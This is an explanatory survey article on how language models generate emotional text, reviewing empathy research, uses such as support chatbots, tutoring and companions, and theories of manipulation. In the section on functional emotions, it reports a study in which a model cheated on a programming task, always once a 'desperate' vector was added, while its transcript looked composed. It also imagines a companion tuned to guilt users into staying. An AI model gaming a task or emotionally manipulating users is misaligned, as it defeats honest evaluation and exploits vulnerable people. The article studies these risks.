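# Emotion generation in language models: uses, risks of emotional persuasion, and safeguards

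## What it means for a language model to generate emotion

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of writing to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. A chatbot composes its replies by making this prediction repeatedly. Because people write angrily, tenderly and in despair, a model that predicts their writing well can produce text in the same moods. Emotionally conditioned generation is the practice of setting the mood deliberately, through an instruction, training or a change to the model's internal activity. Developers use it in support chatbots, tutoring, customer service, health messages, games and companion apps.

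A student whose class presentation has gone badly might write to a support chatbot, "I am not capable enough, and this failure shows I cannot do well." One chatbot might answer, "Stressful thoughts can be reviewed after the event," and another, "It is understandable to feel upset after a setback." The wording comes from *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which tested replies drafted with a chatbot in several styles on 389 adults.

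Four things could be happening in the warmer exchange. The model may have recognised that the student is upset. Its reply expresses an emotion, mild concern, which anyone can check by reading it. The reply may induce an emotion in the student, perhaps relief or irritation at a stock phrase. And something in the system might feel concern, though nobody knows how to establish whether it does. Evidence that the text expresses an emotion doesn't show that it induces one in the reader, or the reverse.

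Recognizing emotion and expressing it are distinct even within a single model. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, examined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They gave it 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labeled with one of ten emotions, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The best version was correct on 63.6% of descriptions outside its training set, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words and 10% for random guessing. The activations therefore gave a real but modest gain of nine percentage points, because much of the emotion could be identified from the words alone.

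The team then had the model answer 200 messages and measured how closely the activations for each message and each reply aligned with the direction of the labelled emotion. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most for "furious" and "angry" and rose for "grateful". A good reply to a furious person is seldom furious, while gratitude can be echoed without harm, and the model had been instructed to act as a medical assistant and answer in a sentence or two, so the drop is not evidence that it lacked empathy. The results show that the emotion detectable in a message and the emotion in the reply are separate quantities, so a developer has to measure both.

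### Cognitive, affective and expressed empathy

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) uses the usual distinction between cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks and feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Williams and Rosman gave eleven language models psychological tests designed for people. On a test of identifying which emotion a described situation would produce, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.80, while psychology students in Sydney scored 0.71. On a questionnaire about affective empathy, GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology undergraduates scored between 44 and 45.

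The second result deserves much less weight than the first. The questionnaire asks respondents to describe their own emotional reactions, and a chatbot answers with whatever its training makes it likely to write about itself. Five of the eleven models scored zero, which looks more like refusal or confusion than a measurement of how little they share people's feelings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern of strong cognitive empathy and weaker affective empathy across several studies, and rightly calls it tentative. The term "affective empathy" also varies in meaning. Bollepally and colleagues use it for the ability to produce a fitting response, which a model could do well without sharing anyone's feelings.

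Expressed empathy is a more workable idea for people building products. It means the empathy a reply conveys in its words, whether or not any feeling lies behind it. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) divided it into three mechanisms in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* and graded each as absent, weak or strong. Their examples all respond to the same post, from someone about to have an anxiety attack.

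| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about feelings the post left out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

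A reply that only gives advice, such as telling the person to talk to friends, scores zero on all three, as would the neutral answer to the student. The warmer answer would probably count as an interpretation, because it names a feeling the student had not mentioned.

Eight trained raters applied the scheme to 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from Reddit. Strong emotional reactions were rare between people too, appearing in only about 6% of the replies. The scheme gives its top grade for emotional reactions to replies that state a feeling, such as "I feel really sad for you." That standard is awkward to apply to chatbots, because a person who writes this is reporting a feeling, while a chatbot is making a claim that nobody can back up. People disagree about whether such claims are deceptive. Sharma and colleagues measured only the empathy a reply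 expresses, which they note may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives.

### Naming the emotion

One way to describe the emotion in a text is to give it two numbers. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited, so panic has low valence and high arousal. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle on these axes in 1980, and Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025), in *AI with Emotions*, used his circle to control the emotion a model expresses. They wrote a value between −1 and 1 for each axis into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation, and told the model to answer as a character in that state.

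Valence and arousal do not fully describe an emotion. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet a frightened user and an angry one need different answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found the same limit inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they identified an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to that concept. They then looked for the axes along which the vectors differed most. The first axis correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and the second with ratings of arousal (0.66). Together, these two axes accounted for 41% of the variation among the vectors, so more than half of the variation lay along other axes.

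Most studies use a short list of basic emotions instead. A typical list, used in Williams and Rosman's test of reading faces, is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Short lists are easy to score, but they leave out loneliness, shame and hope, which users of a support chatbot will express. Longer lists cover more emotions, but their labels overlap. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, has 28 labels. The classifier that Ishikawa and Yoshino used to judge their models' output agrees with those labels 58.9% of the time, partly because it picks similar labels, such as joy instead of amusement. Whether a study reports that a model "expressed sadness" therefore depends on which emotions were on its list and on the person or classifier that scored the output.

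### From ELIZA to general assistants

Computer programs produced sympathetic-sounding text long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned a sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template attached to that keyword, and reassembled the pieces inside a stock phrase. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X". When a user typed that her boyfriend said she was depressed, the program printed that it was sorry to hear it, although it contained only rules about words and no information about what depression is.

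Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can ask a naive question without seeming ignorant. The user assumes the question has a purpose, which preserves a "sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum said explicitly that users themselves contributed the insight they found in the program.

His secretary's response to the program alarmed Weizenbaum. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his later accounts. In 1967 he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is one anecdote, and the project's historians found several versions of the famous printed dialogue, with signs of tidying before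 publication. It is very weak evidence of how often people respond this way, but it did show that a knowledgeable user can.

Three decades later, Picard (1997) gave the subject a name and a research programme in *Affective Computing*, which defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The book distinguishes computers that recognise emotions from computers that express them and computers that "have" them (the quotation marks are Picard's). Picard (1999), in *Affective Computing for HCI*, reported a test of whether a machine with no feelings of caring could comfort people, using 70 users with various levels of frustration. A text-only program offered some of them sympathy and active listening without ever using the word "I". Their behaviour afterwards indicated significantly less frustration than that of users in two comparison conditions.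 So a program could ease users' feelings by expressing concern it did not feel, without pretending to be a person.

Researchers next collected examples. EmpatheticDialogues, the source of the descriptions and messages that Bollepally and colleagues used, contains about 25,000 conversations that crowdworkers wrote about emotional situations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions. Collections like this suit fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change how it responds. Sharma and colleagues objected that grounding a conversation in an emotion leaves the empathy implicit, because the label records what the speaker felt but not whether the reply conveyed any understanding of it.

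General assistants now express emotion without being asked to, such as enthusiasm about a creative project or concern about bad news. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the research paper, traces this to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict human writing, and representing emotion helps because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. In the second, developers train the model to play an assistant. They cannot specify the assistant's behaviour for every situation, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from the first stage.

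In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second stage of training strengthened the activity of vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". If a company builds a chatbot on another company's model and gives no instructions about tone, the chatbot will still have a tone produced by the other company's training.

### What "functional emotions" are

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of a human under the influence of an emotion and are caused by internal representations of the emotion concept. The evidence for calling them functional comes from experiments that altered the model's activations. In one programming task that demanded an unrealistically fast solution, the model cheated in 30% of ordinary runs, in every run when the researchers added the "desperate"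 vector to the activations, and in none when they subtracted it.

In the published transcript from the runs with added desperation, the writing shows no clear sign of emotion. This is useful for developers to know because a reply can read as composed even when the representations driving it are not those of composure. A warm reply also does not guarantee that the model feels warmth.

The paper leaves open whether the model feels anything, and it lists ways in which the representations differ from human emotion. A model has no heartbeat or hormones. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, a character in a story and the assistant. They also follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad through a cheerful sentence. These findings come from one model, studied by the company that made it. The phrase "functional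 emotions" is easy to read too much into, and a chatbot's statement that it is happy or hurt is not evidence of whether it feels anything.

### From the text to the person's life

The wording of a reply affects the student's wellbeing only through several steps. The text has to express an emotion, and the student has to feel something on reading it. That feeling may change what the student believes about themselves, for instance that they are incapable, and the belief may affect whether they sign up for the next presentation or avoid it. Over weeks or months, this behaviour may make the student's life better or worse. A salesman or a propagandist uses the same steps but aims only to change behaviour.

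Readers respond to more than the words. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but this advantage disappeared when they believed that an AI had written them. High ratings also don't determine what people choose. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that participants made this choice even though they also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies.

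The experiment by Liu and colleagues tests the middle of the chain. It was a randomised trial, in which chance decided which reply each participant read, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the replies rather than to the kind of person who prefers them. Each participant read about an everyday setback, rated how believable a negative thought about it was, rated their own negative feelings, read one reply, and then repeated both ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7. The replies were neutral, empathetic, Socratic (asking what evidence supported the thought) or integrated (offering sympathy first and then asking questions).

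| Reply, compared with neutral | Change in negative feeling | Change in belief in the negative thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathetic | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| Socratic | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Integrated | −0.59 | −0.73 |

An effect size expresses how large a difference is, often in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Measured against the spread of final belief scores in the neutral group, the empathetic replies shifted belief by about 0.4 standard deviations and the Socratic replies by about 0.6. The empathetic replies eased distress more, so someone who tested only for relief would have chosen them and missed their weaker effect on belief. This pattern also suggests that replies can change beliefs without working through feelings at all. However, participants found the Socratic replies the most preachy and pressuring of the four kinds.

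The setbacks were hypothetical, and most participants were students. They gave their second ratings immediately after reading a single reply that researchers had edited in advance. The researchers did not observe whether participants went on to give a presentation, or how they felt a month later.

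## Choosing a use for emotional output

A developer might use emotional text for many purposes, such as comforting a student after a failed presentation. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a tutor could express joy at a correct answer, or frustration when a student has misunderstood something important. The same warm sentence can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, depending on who reads it and what they do next.

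| Use | What the emotion is for | Who gains | Who pays | Cost of a wrong tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | Relief, a sense of being heard | People with no therapist, or nobody they want to tell | The user, in privacy and perhaps in help not sought elsewhere | A distressed person feels dismissed, or feels soothed when they need urgent help |
| Assisting peer supporters | More empathy in a person's own reply | Untrained supporters and the people they answer | Supporters whose own skill may fade | The recipient doubts that a person wrote the reply |
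| Clinicians' messages | Less anxiety, more trust, better adherence to treatment | Patients, and staff with full inboxes | Staff, who must check every draft | False reassurance about a serious symptom |
| Tutoring | Persistence after mistakes | Students and schools | Students who get praise in place of criticism | Praise hides an error or sounds fake |
| Customer service | Calming an annoyed customer | Mostly the company | The customer, and the worker who takes over the chat | The customer gets angrier |
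| Game characters | A believable story | Players and the studio | Players, if a character's feelings serve to sell things | A scene falls flat |
| Simulated patients | Realistic practice | Trainee therapists and their later clients | Those clients, if trainees learn bad habits | Trainees learn the wrong response |
| Companionship | Company | Lonely people, and a provider that earns from continued use | The user, in time and perhaps in other relationships | Hurt, or deeper reliance |

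### Who already uses chatbots for support

Many people already get emotional support from chatbots not built for it. In April 2024, Luo, Wang and colleagues asked 4,387 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, what they used AI for, and about 10% chose emotional support and mental health (*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, 2025). This figure is a poor guide to how common the habit is now, because it is more than two years old and paid survey-takers are not a cross-section of the public.

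The team then questioned 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT this way. About 58% had seen a therapist or were seeing one, so many could compare it with therapy. Roughly three quarters used ChatGPT for support a couple of times a month or less, and 6% used it daily or almost daily. Some wanted help with anxiety or advice about a breakup. Others asked whether their reaction to something was normal, and some just wanted company or a place to vent. They often said they chose ChatGPT because a friend might worry, judge them or tire of the subject. They also liked getting an immediate answer.

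Of these users, 73% called ChatGPT helpful or very helpful, and only one said it didn't help at all. The ratings were this high partly because Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice, which removed the people who tried it and gave up.

Dissatisfied users described replies as generic, repetitive or cold. One woman complained that the chatbot sounded cold and official when it urged her to seek medical help. Such answers probably came from the model's safety rules, but users attributed them to the chatbot's manner. Developers therefore need to get both the content and the tone of a referral right, because someone who feels brushed off may not follow the advice.

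### What outside raters can judge

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues had healthcare professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit with answers from verified physicians. The professionals rated the chatbot's answers as better and more empathetic, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The chatbot's answers were also significantly longer, which may explain part of the preference.

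Dariya Ovsyannikova and two colleagues at the University of Toronto, who wrote that paper, ran four experiments with 556 people. One compared GPT-4 with five volunteers trained to answer a crisis telephone line. Participants read ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a volunteer and one from GPT-4, and rated both replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the volunteers' 3.47. GPT-4 still scored higher, but by less, when labels showed which replies came from AI.

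These ratings do not show that GPT-4 would help a distressed person. The researchers wrote the ten accounts, so no distressed person received the replies, and the raters could not know whether a reply would have left someone less upset afterwards. Crisis volunteers also do much of their work by asking questions and listening to the answers, which is not possible in a single written paragraph.

In the same paper, ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing scored no lower than the crisis volunteers. This suggests that compassion ratings miss skills the volunteers learn in training, such as how to find out whether a caller is in danger, although it's also possible that the training doesn't improve written replies.

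Raters also have little chance to get bored with a chatbot's habits. Zhou, Cai and Zhang (2025) note in *Empathy Simulation in Large Language Models* that ChatGPT often restates the user's emotion before adding information, which users may find tiresome. This may seem attentive to a rater who reads one reply to each person, but may irritate someone who writes every evening. To learn whether a chatbot helps, researchers have to measure its users before and after they use it, and compare the changes with those in a comparison group.

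### Helping a person write the reply

A developer can also leave the conversation to a person and have the model suggest wording. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, tested this with HAILEY, a program that read a peer supporter's draft and suggested sentences to add or use as replacements. For example, it might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" In the trial, 300 supporters from TalkLife had a short lesson in empathy and were randomly assigned to write replies to ten real posts with or without HAILEY.

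Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 on an automatic empathy score from 0 to 6, 19.6% higher than the 1.48 average for replies written without it. Among supporters who said they found the writing difficult, the increase was 39%. Other TalkLife users preferred the assisted replies 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37%. The percentage increases make the improvement look slightly larger than it was, since even the assisted replies scored under a third of the maximum. Sharma and colleagues excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, and they again measured only expressed empathy.

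By 2025 counsellors were using a similar tool in live crisis conversations. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an Indian WhatsApp helpline where counsellors could ask a model for a complete draft and then edit, send or discard it. Of 56 counsellors surveyed, 98% found the tool helpful and 79% said it reduced their stress.

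The counsellors' edits are more informative than their survey answers. The counsellors substantially changed 27,778 drafts, removing expressions of empathy from 33.5% and adding them to only 7.5%. Another language model classified the edits, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. A tool that adds empathy is probably most useful to people who express too little of it. HAILEY's users were mostly amateurs on a site where strong empathy is rare. Most of the surveyed counsellors had postgraduate degrees in psychology, and the model often supplied more sympathy than they wanted.

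The counsellors also named drawbacks. Some feared that their own skills would fade, and 16% of those surveyed mentioned clients who had asked whether they were talking to an AI. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether the clients were better off.

Doctors and nurses face a similar choice when they answer patients' written questions. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* links empathy in the clinic with less anxiety, more trust and better adherence to treatment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies or better, and several studies found the drafts more empathetic. Yet in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on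 generative AI for drafting responses* describes a pilot with 162 staff, who used about 20% of the drafts and saved no measurable time. The measured benefit was to the staff, whose scores for task load and exhaustion fell, although they complained about the drafts' tone, among other things.

### Tutoring and customer service

Tutors encourage students to keep them working after a mistake. In *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (2024), Alsaiari and colleagues randomly assigned 425 participants in higher education to neutral AI feedback or to AI feedback with motivational elements. The motivational version reduced anger about receiving feedback, and participants thought it was more beneficial. It had no significant effect on how much they engaged with the feedback or on the quality of their work.

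*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) found that, among 199 participants, those who got encouragement and hints before the correct answer found the feedback more supportive but learned significantly less than those who got the answer directly. The encouragement may not have caused the difference, because that group also had to wait for the answer.

*Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,718 moments when students using an AI tutor expressed confusion. When the tutor replied with an example or comparison, the student's next message was more likely to show understanding. Sympathy and encouragement had no detectable link with understanding, and longer replies were associated with more confusion. The study was observational, but its findings agree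 with those of the trial of 425 participants. Warmth makes feedback more pleasant, but there is little evidence so far that it helps people learn.

Experienced teachers may like an AI tutor's warmth more than students do. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 80% of raters with teaching experience preferred the AI tutor's empathy more often than the human tutor's. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that a human tutor who supervised an AI in British classrooms thought its emojis came across as "a bit fake" and said that students noticed. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) interviewed 27 programming students for *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, and many doubted that an AI could care about them at all.

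A friendly tone can also take the place of precise criticism, which is more useful to a student trying to improve an essay. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that several models wrote upbeat comments full of "let's" and "I love this" when a prompt described a student as unmotivated, but gave precise criticism to students described as motivated.

Companies hope that sensitive replies will calm annoyed customers. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) cites early evidence for this but notes that researchers had not yet studied it comprehensively. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger field experiment, run in August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. The experiment randomly chose which of 647 service workers would supervise an AI that answered routine enquiries. Ratings for those enquiries fell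 by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, although customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

Ratings fell most when software detected a frustrated customer and passed the chat to a worker. The final rating was 0.93 points lower than in similar chats that people had handled throughout, and repeat contacts rose by six percentage points. Workers sent fewer messages in these chats than in other handovers, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had lost hope of rescuing the chat. When workers chose to step in earlier, the drop was 0.52 points. These comparisons rely on matching similar chats, so the frustrated customers may have been harder to please from the start.

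Chats that the AI finished alone were quick and solved as many problems as human workers did, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's style of communication lowered the ratings. They did not vary its tone, so a warmer AI might have done better or annoyed people more. For now, companies have better evidence for handing chats to a person early than for making the AI's apologies more sympathetic.

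### Game characters and simulated patients

The case for using emotional output in games is that failures do little harm. A character's rage or grief is part of a story the player has chosen to enter, and a wrong tone usually does no worse than spoil a scene. The risk is greater if the studio uses the character's feelings to sell things or to stop the player from logging off, because the character then works much like a companion. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested how well models express emotions on demand, but did not study players.

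A simulated patient is also fictional, but its emotions have to help the trainee learn. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors practise on simulated patients and randomly assigned some to also get AI feedback on their replies. The feedback group improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. Among those who only practised, empathy fell by about half a standard deviation, ending 0.72 standard deviations below that of the feedback group.

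Louie and colleagues attribute the decline to the patients' emotional responses. The simulated patients were consistently sceptical of advice, and trainees in both groups learned to give less of it. But the patients responded the same way to empathetic and unempathetic replies, so practice alone gave trainees no reason to show empathy. For this use, a simulated patient's tone is wrong if it never softens when a trainee shows understanding.

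Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes*, found less favourable results. They gave 87 psychology students and trainee therapists either four sessions with an AI patient, with automated feedback, or four videos of role-played therapy. Both groups rated themselves more competent afterwards, with no advantage for the AI patients. Louie and colleagues instead scored what trainees wrote, and that measure deserves more weight because people can easily feel more competent after watching a good video without being able to do what it shows.

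### Choosing between a simulated patient and a companion

Suppose a small team can build either a simulated patient for a counselling course or a companion for lonely adults. Both need a model that can express sadness, affection and irritation convincingly throughout a long conversation.

Some evidence suggests that simulated patients help trainees modestly. Trainees ask better questions and offer better reflections after a 75-minute session, if they also get feedback. It is unknown whether their clients do any better. The companion might do far more good, because loneliness can last for years. Some of the ChatGPT users Luo and colleagues questioned felt they had a good listener, but one of them felt "like a loser" and rather empty for having turned to a machine.

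Lonely adults are more exposed to harm than trainees. A trainee knows that the conversation is an exercise, can discuss it with teachers and classmates, and has agreed to be criticised. A lonely adult may have nobody else who would notice if the conversations were going badly, and may find them easier than meeting people.

The financial incentives also differ. A college wants competent graduates, and the trainee stops using the product when the course ends. A companion that charges a monthly subscription earns more the longer each user stays, so its provider loses income when a user makes friends and cancels. The provider cannot tell from its revenue whether the companion's warmth helps users or merely keeps them subscribed.

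Mistakes are easier to undo when emotional output is used to train people than when it is used for companionship. A supervisor can correct a trainee's bad habit before it affects a client, although any habit the supervisor misses will harm clients. A provider could switch off a companion quickly, but some users would lose something they had come to depend on, and they would not get back the months when they might have found other company.

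The team should build the simulated patient, with feedback, and make sure it responds to empathy. The companion would become a reasonable choice if a trial had shown that its users went on to spend more time with other people, and if someone other than the lonely person paid for it. The payer could be a health service that renewed the contract only while users kept spending more time with others.

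## Telling emotional support from manipulation

The intention to influence someone's emotions cannot be what makes manipulation wrong, because emotional support involves the same intention. A friend who comforts a student after a failed presentation intends to change how the student feels, just as a salesman does when he makes a customer anxious and then offers a remedy. A company building a support chatbot therefore needs another way to tell support from manipulation.

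Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation but have not agreed on one. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, tricking them, or pressuring them. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, defends one of the competing views, but he presents the objections to it fairly.

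### Theories of manipulation and their hard cases

The usual example of bypassing reason is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a drink. Most everyday manipulation doesn't meet that standard. A person being guilt-tripped still deliberates, but guilt affects what they decide. A looser version of the theory counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which is far too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking may frighten a smoker without telling them anything new, yet they don't seem manipulative. The looser version would also count comfort as manipulation, because kind words work partly through their kindness. A defender could reply that fitting emotions are part of reasoning well, but would then have to say which emotions are fitting, and that is close to the original question.

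*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters in the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal. In one example, Jack and his partner Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack brings them up, hoping that she will be too anxious to argue. Her fear is reasonable, but Jack is using it to influence a decision it has nothing to do with.

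This theory accounts well for comfort. A student who decides they are incapable after one bad presentation feels more despair than the facts justify. A friend who eases that despair, even without offering an argument, brings it closer to a justified level.

It is hard to decide whose idea of the right emotional direction should count. Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard for fitting emotion, so he judges manipulation by the influencer's own view of what is fitting. He accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes a misleading advertisement isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely says the earth is flat isn't lying. This standard is hard to apply to chatbots, because a founder may honestly believe that everybody would be happier with a companion app, and nobody knows whether the model has any view about which emotions would suit a user.

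*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", typically by exploiting some weakness. Suppose someone loves martinis but has good reason not to drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, and the person can take that into account. Susser and colleagues say that friends who quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person is sure to see them are manipulating, even though the person agrees that it would be better not to drink.

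An open guilt trip is the hard case because many people would call it manipulative, yet it conceals nothing. Susser and colleagues deny that it is manipulation. They say it is coercion if the target can't resist, and persuasion by a bad reason if the target could have resisted but gave in. This account is consistent, but its definition of manipulation is too narrow. A companion that answered every goodbye with "Leaving me already?" would be making its appeal openly. Under this theory, it would count as manipulative only because of something the user couldn't see, such as the provider having tuned the reply to lengthen conversations.

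Pressure naturally explains guilt trips and nagging, but it does not explain all manipulation. On the pressure account, manipulation falls somewhere between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. The encyclopedia entry quotes a case from medical ethics in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in for the sake of the relationship. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, however, Iago manipulates Othello without pressure, by leaving a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Even that may be too broad, since a chatbot that kept urging a person in danger to phone for help would also be applying pressure.

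Noggle's more recent theory, from a 2025 book, treats both trickery and pressure as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. A person under pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, suggests identifying the feature that provoked the accusation of manipulation and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Legislators need definitions, but a developer can follow Barnhill's advice and ask whether a message is false, hidden, out of proportion or hard to refuse.

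Manipulation can be objectionable even when it is well intended. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say that the friend acted rightly on balance, but that an honest method would have been better. Similarly, if a support chatbot's misleading message gets users to do something healthy, the developer still has a reason to look for a truthful message that works as well.

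### The dispute over artificial empathy

Some critics think a chatbot's sympathy is a problem even when it isn't meant to influence anyone, because it is a kind of pretence. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather made this argument about health care. According to The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they hold that simulating empathy with AI is both impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy.

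*AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) is associated with a different objection, that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them in particular, and a chatbot's sympathy takes no effort. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that people learn something from an empathetic response about how close they are to the person responding and what that person is likely to do in future. For example, a friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning has given some evidence that they would also help with a hospital visit. The signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or is automated. This would explain why, in the experiments described earlier, people thought less of supportive replies once they believed that an AI had written them.

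*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that a machine's expressions of empathy could do people good, and leaves aside whether the machine can have empathy. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group, whereas ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies when the researchers tried it. The paper also cites research in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person, because they worried less about being judged, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a human.

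The evidence about bias is thin. It comes from their own trials with prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments, and other researchers have since found that models change their tone depending on how a prompt describes a student. The claim about fatigue is stronger, since a program does not tire of reading sad messages, although its replies can become repetitive. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that the wider claim, that AI is better at empathy than people, is based on replies to short emotional passages.

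Inzlicht and colleagues answer the charge that artificial empathy is pretence by arguing that people become absorbed in television characters they know to be fictional, and may likewise benefit from sympathy they know to be simulated. But they call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer artificial empathy without saying where it comes from. A critic could answer that a lonely user may well come to count on a chatbot in a way that nobody counts on a television character.

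Both sides also worry about the effect on human relationships. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that endless, effortless sympathy could make human friends seem grudging by comparison, and that people who leave comforting to machines may get worse at it. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) take the pessimistic view in a book chapter titled *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*. In the same volume, Landes and Everett's *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* favours a use closer to HAILEY, the program that suggested kinder wording to peer supporters. Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves cautious optimists and have continued to defend their position in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*.

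Whether a chatbot without feelings can empathise depends partly on what "empathise" means, and the answer doesn't settle whether its replies help. The moral objection to chatbot support is strong when a hospital uses it to replace a nurse who would have sat with the patient, and much weaker when the person would otherwise have had nobody to talk to at that hour. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) answers "It Depends" in its subtitle, which seems right because helping someone calm down before an exam requires much less of a system than being someone's closest confidant.

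Perry's objection still holds. A chatbot can offer relief, but not the commitment that human sympathy usually signals. It can say "That sounds exhausting" without promising anything, but "I'll always be here for you" is a promise the model has no power to keep, because the provider may change or close the product.

### What changes when the speaker is a model

When a provider adjusts a chatbot's tone, the change can reach all of its users at once, whereas a manipulative friend targets only one person or a few at a time. A line that persuades one lonely person in fifty to stay another half hour would be hard to notice in any single transcript, but it could still affect a great many people.

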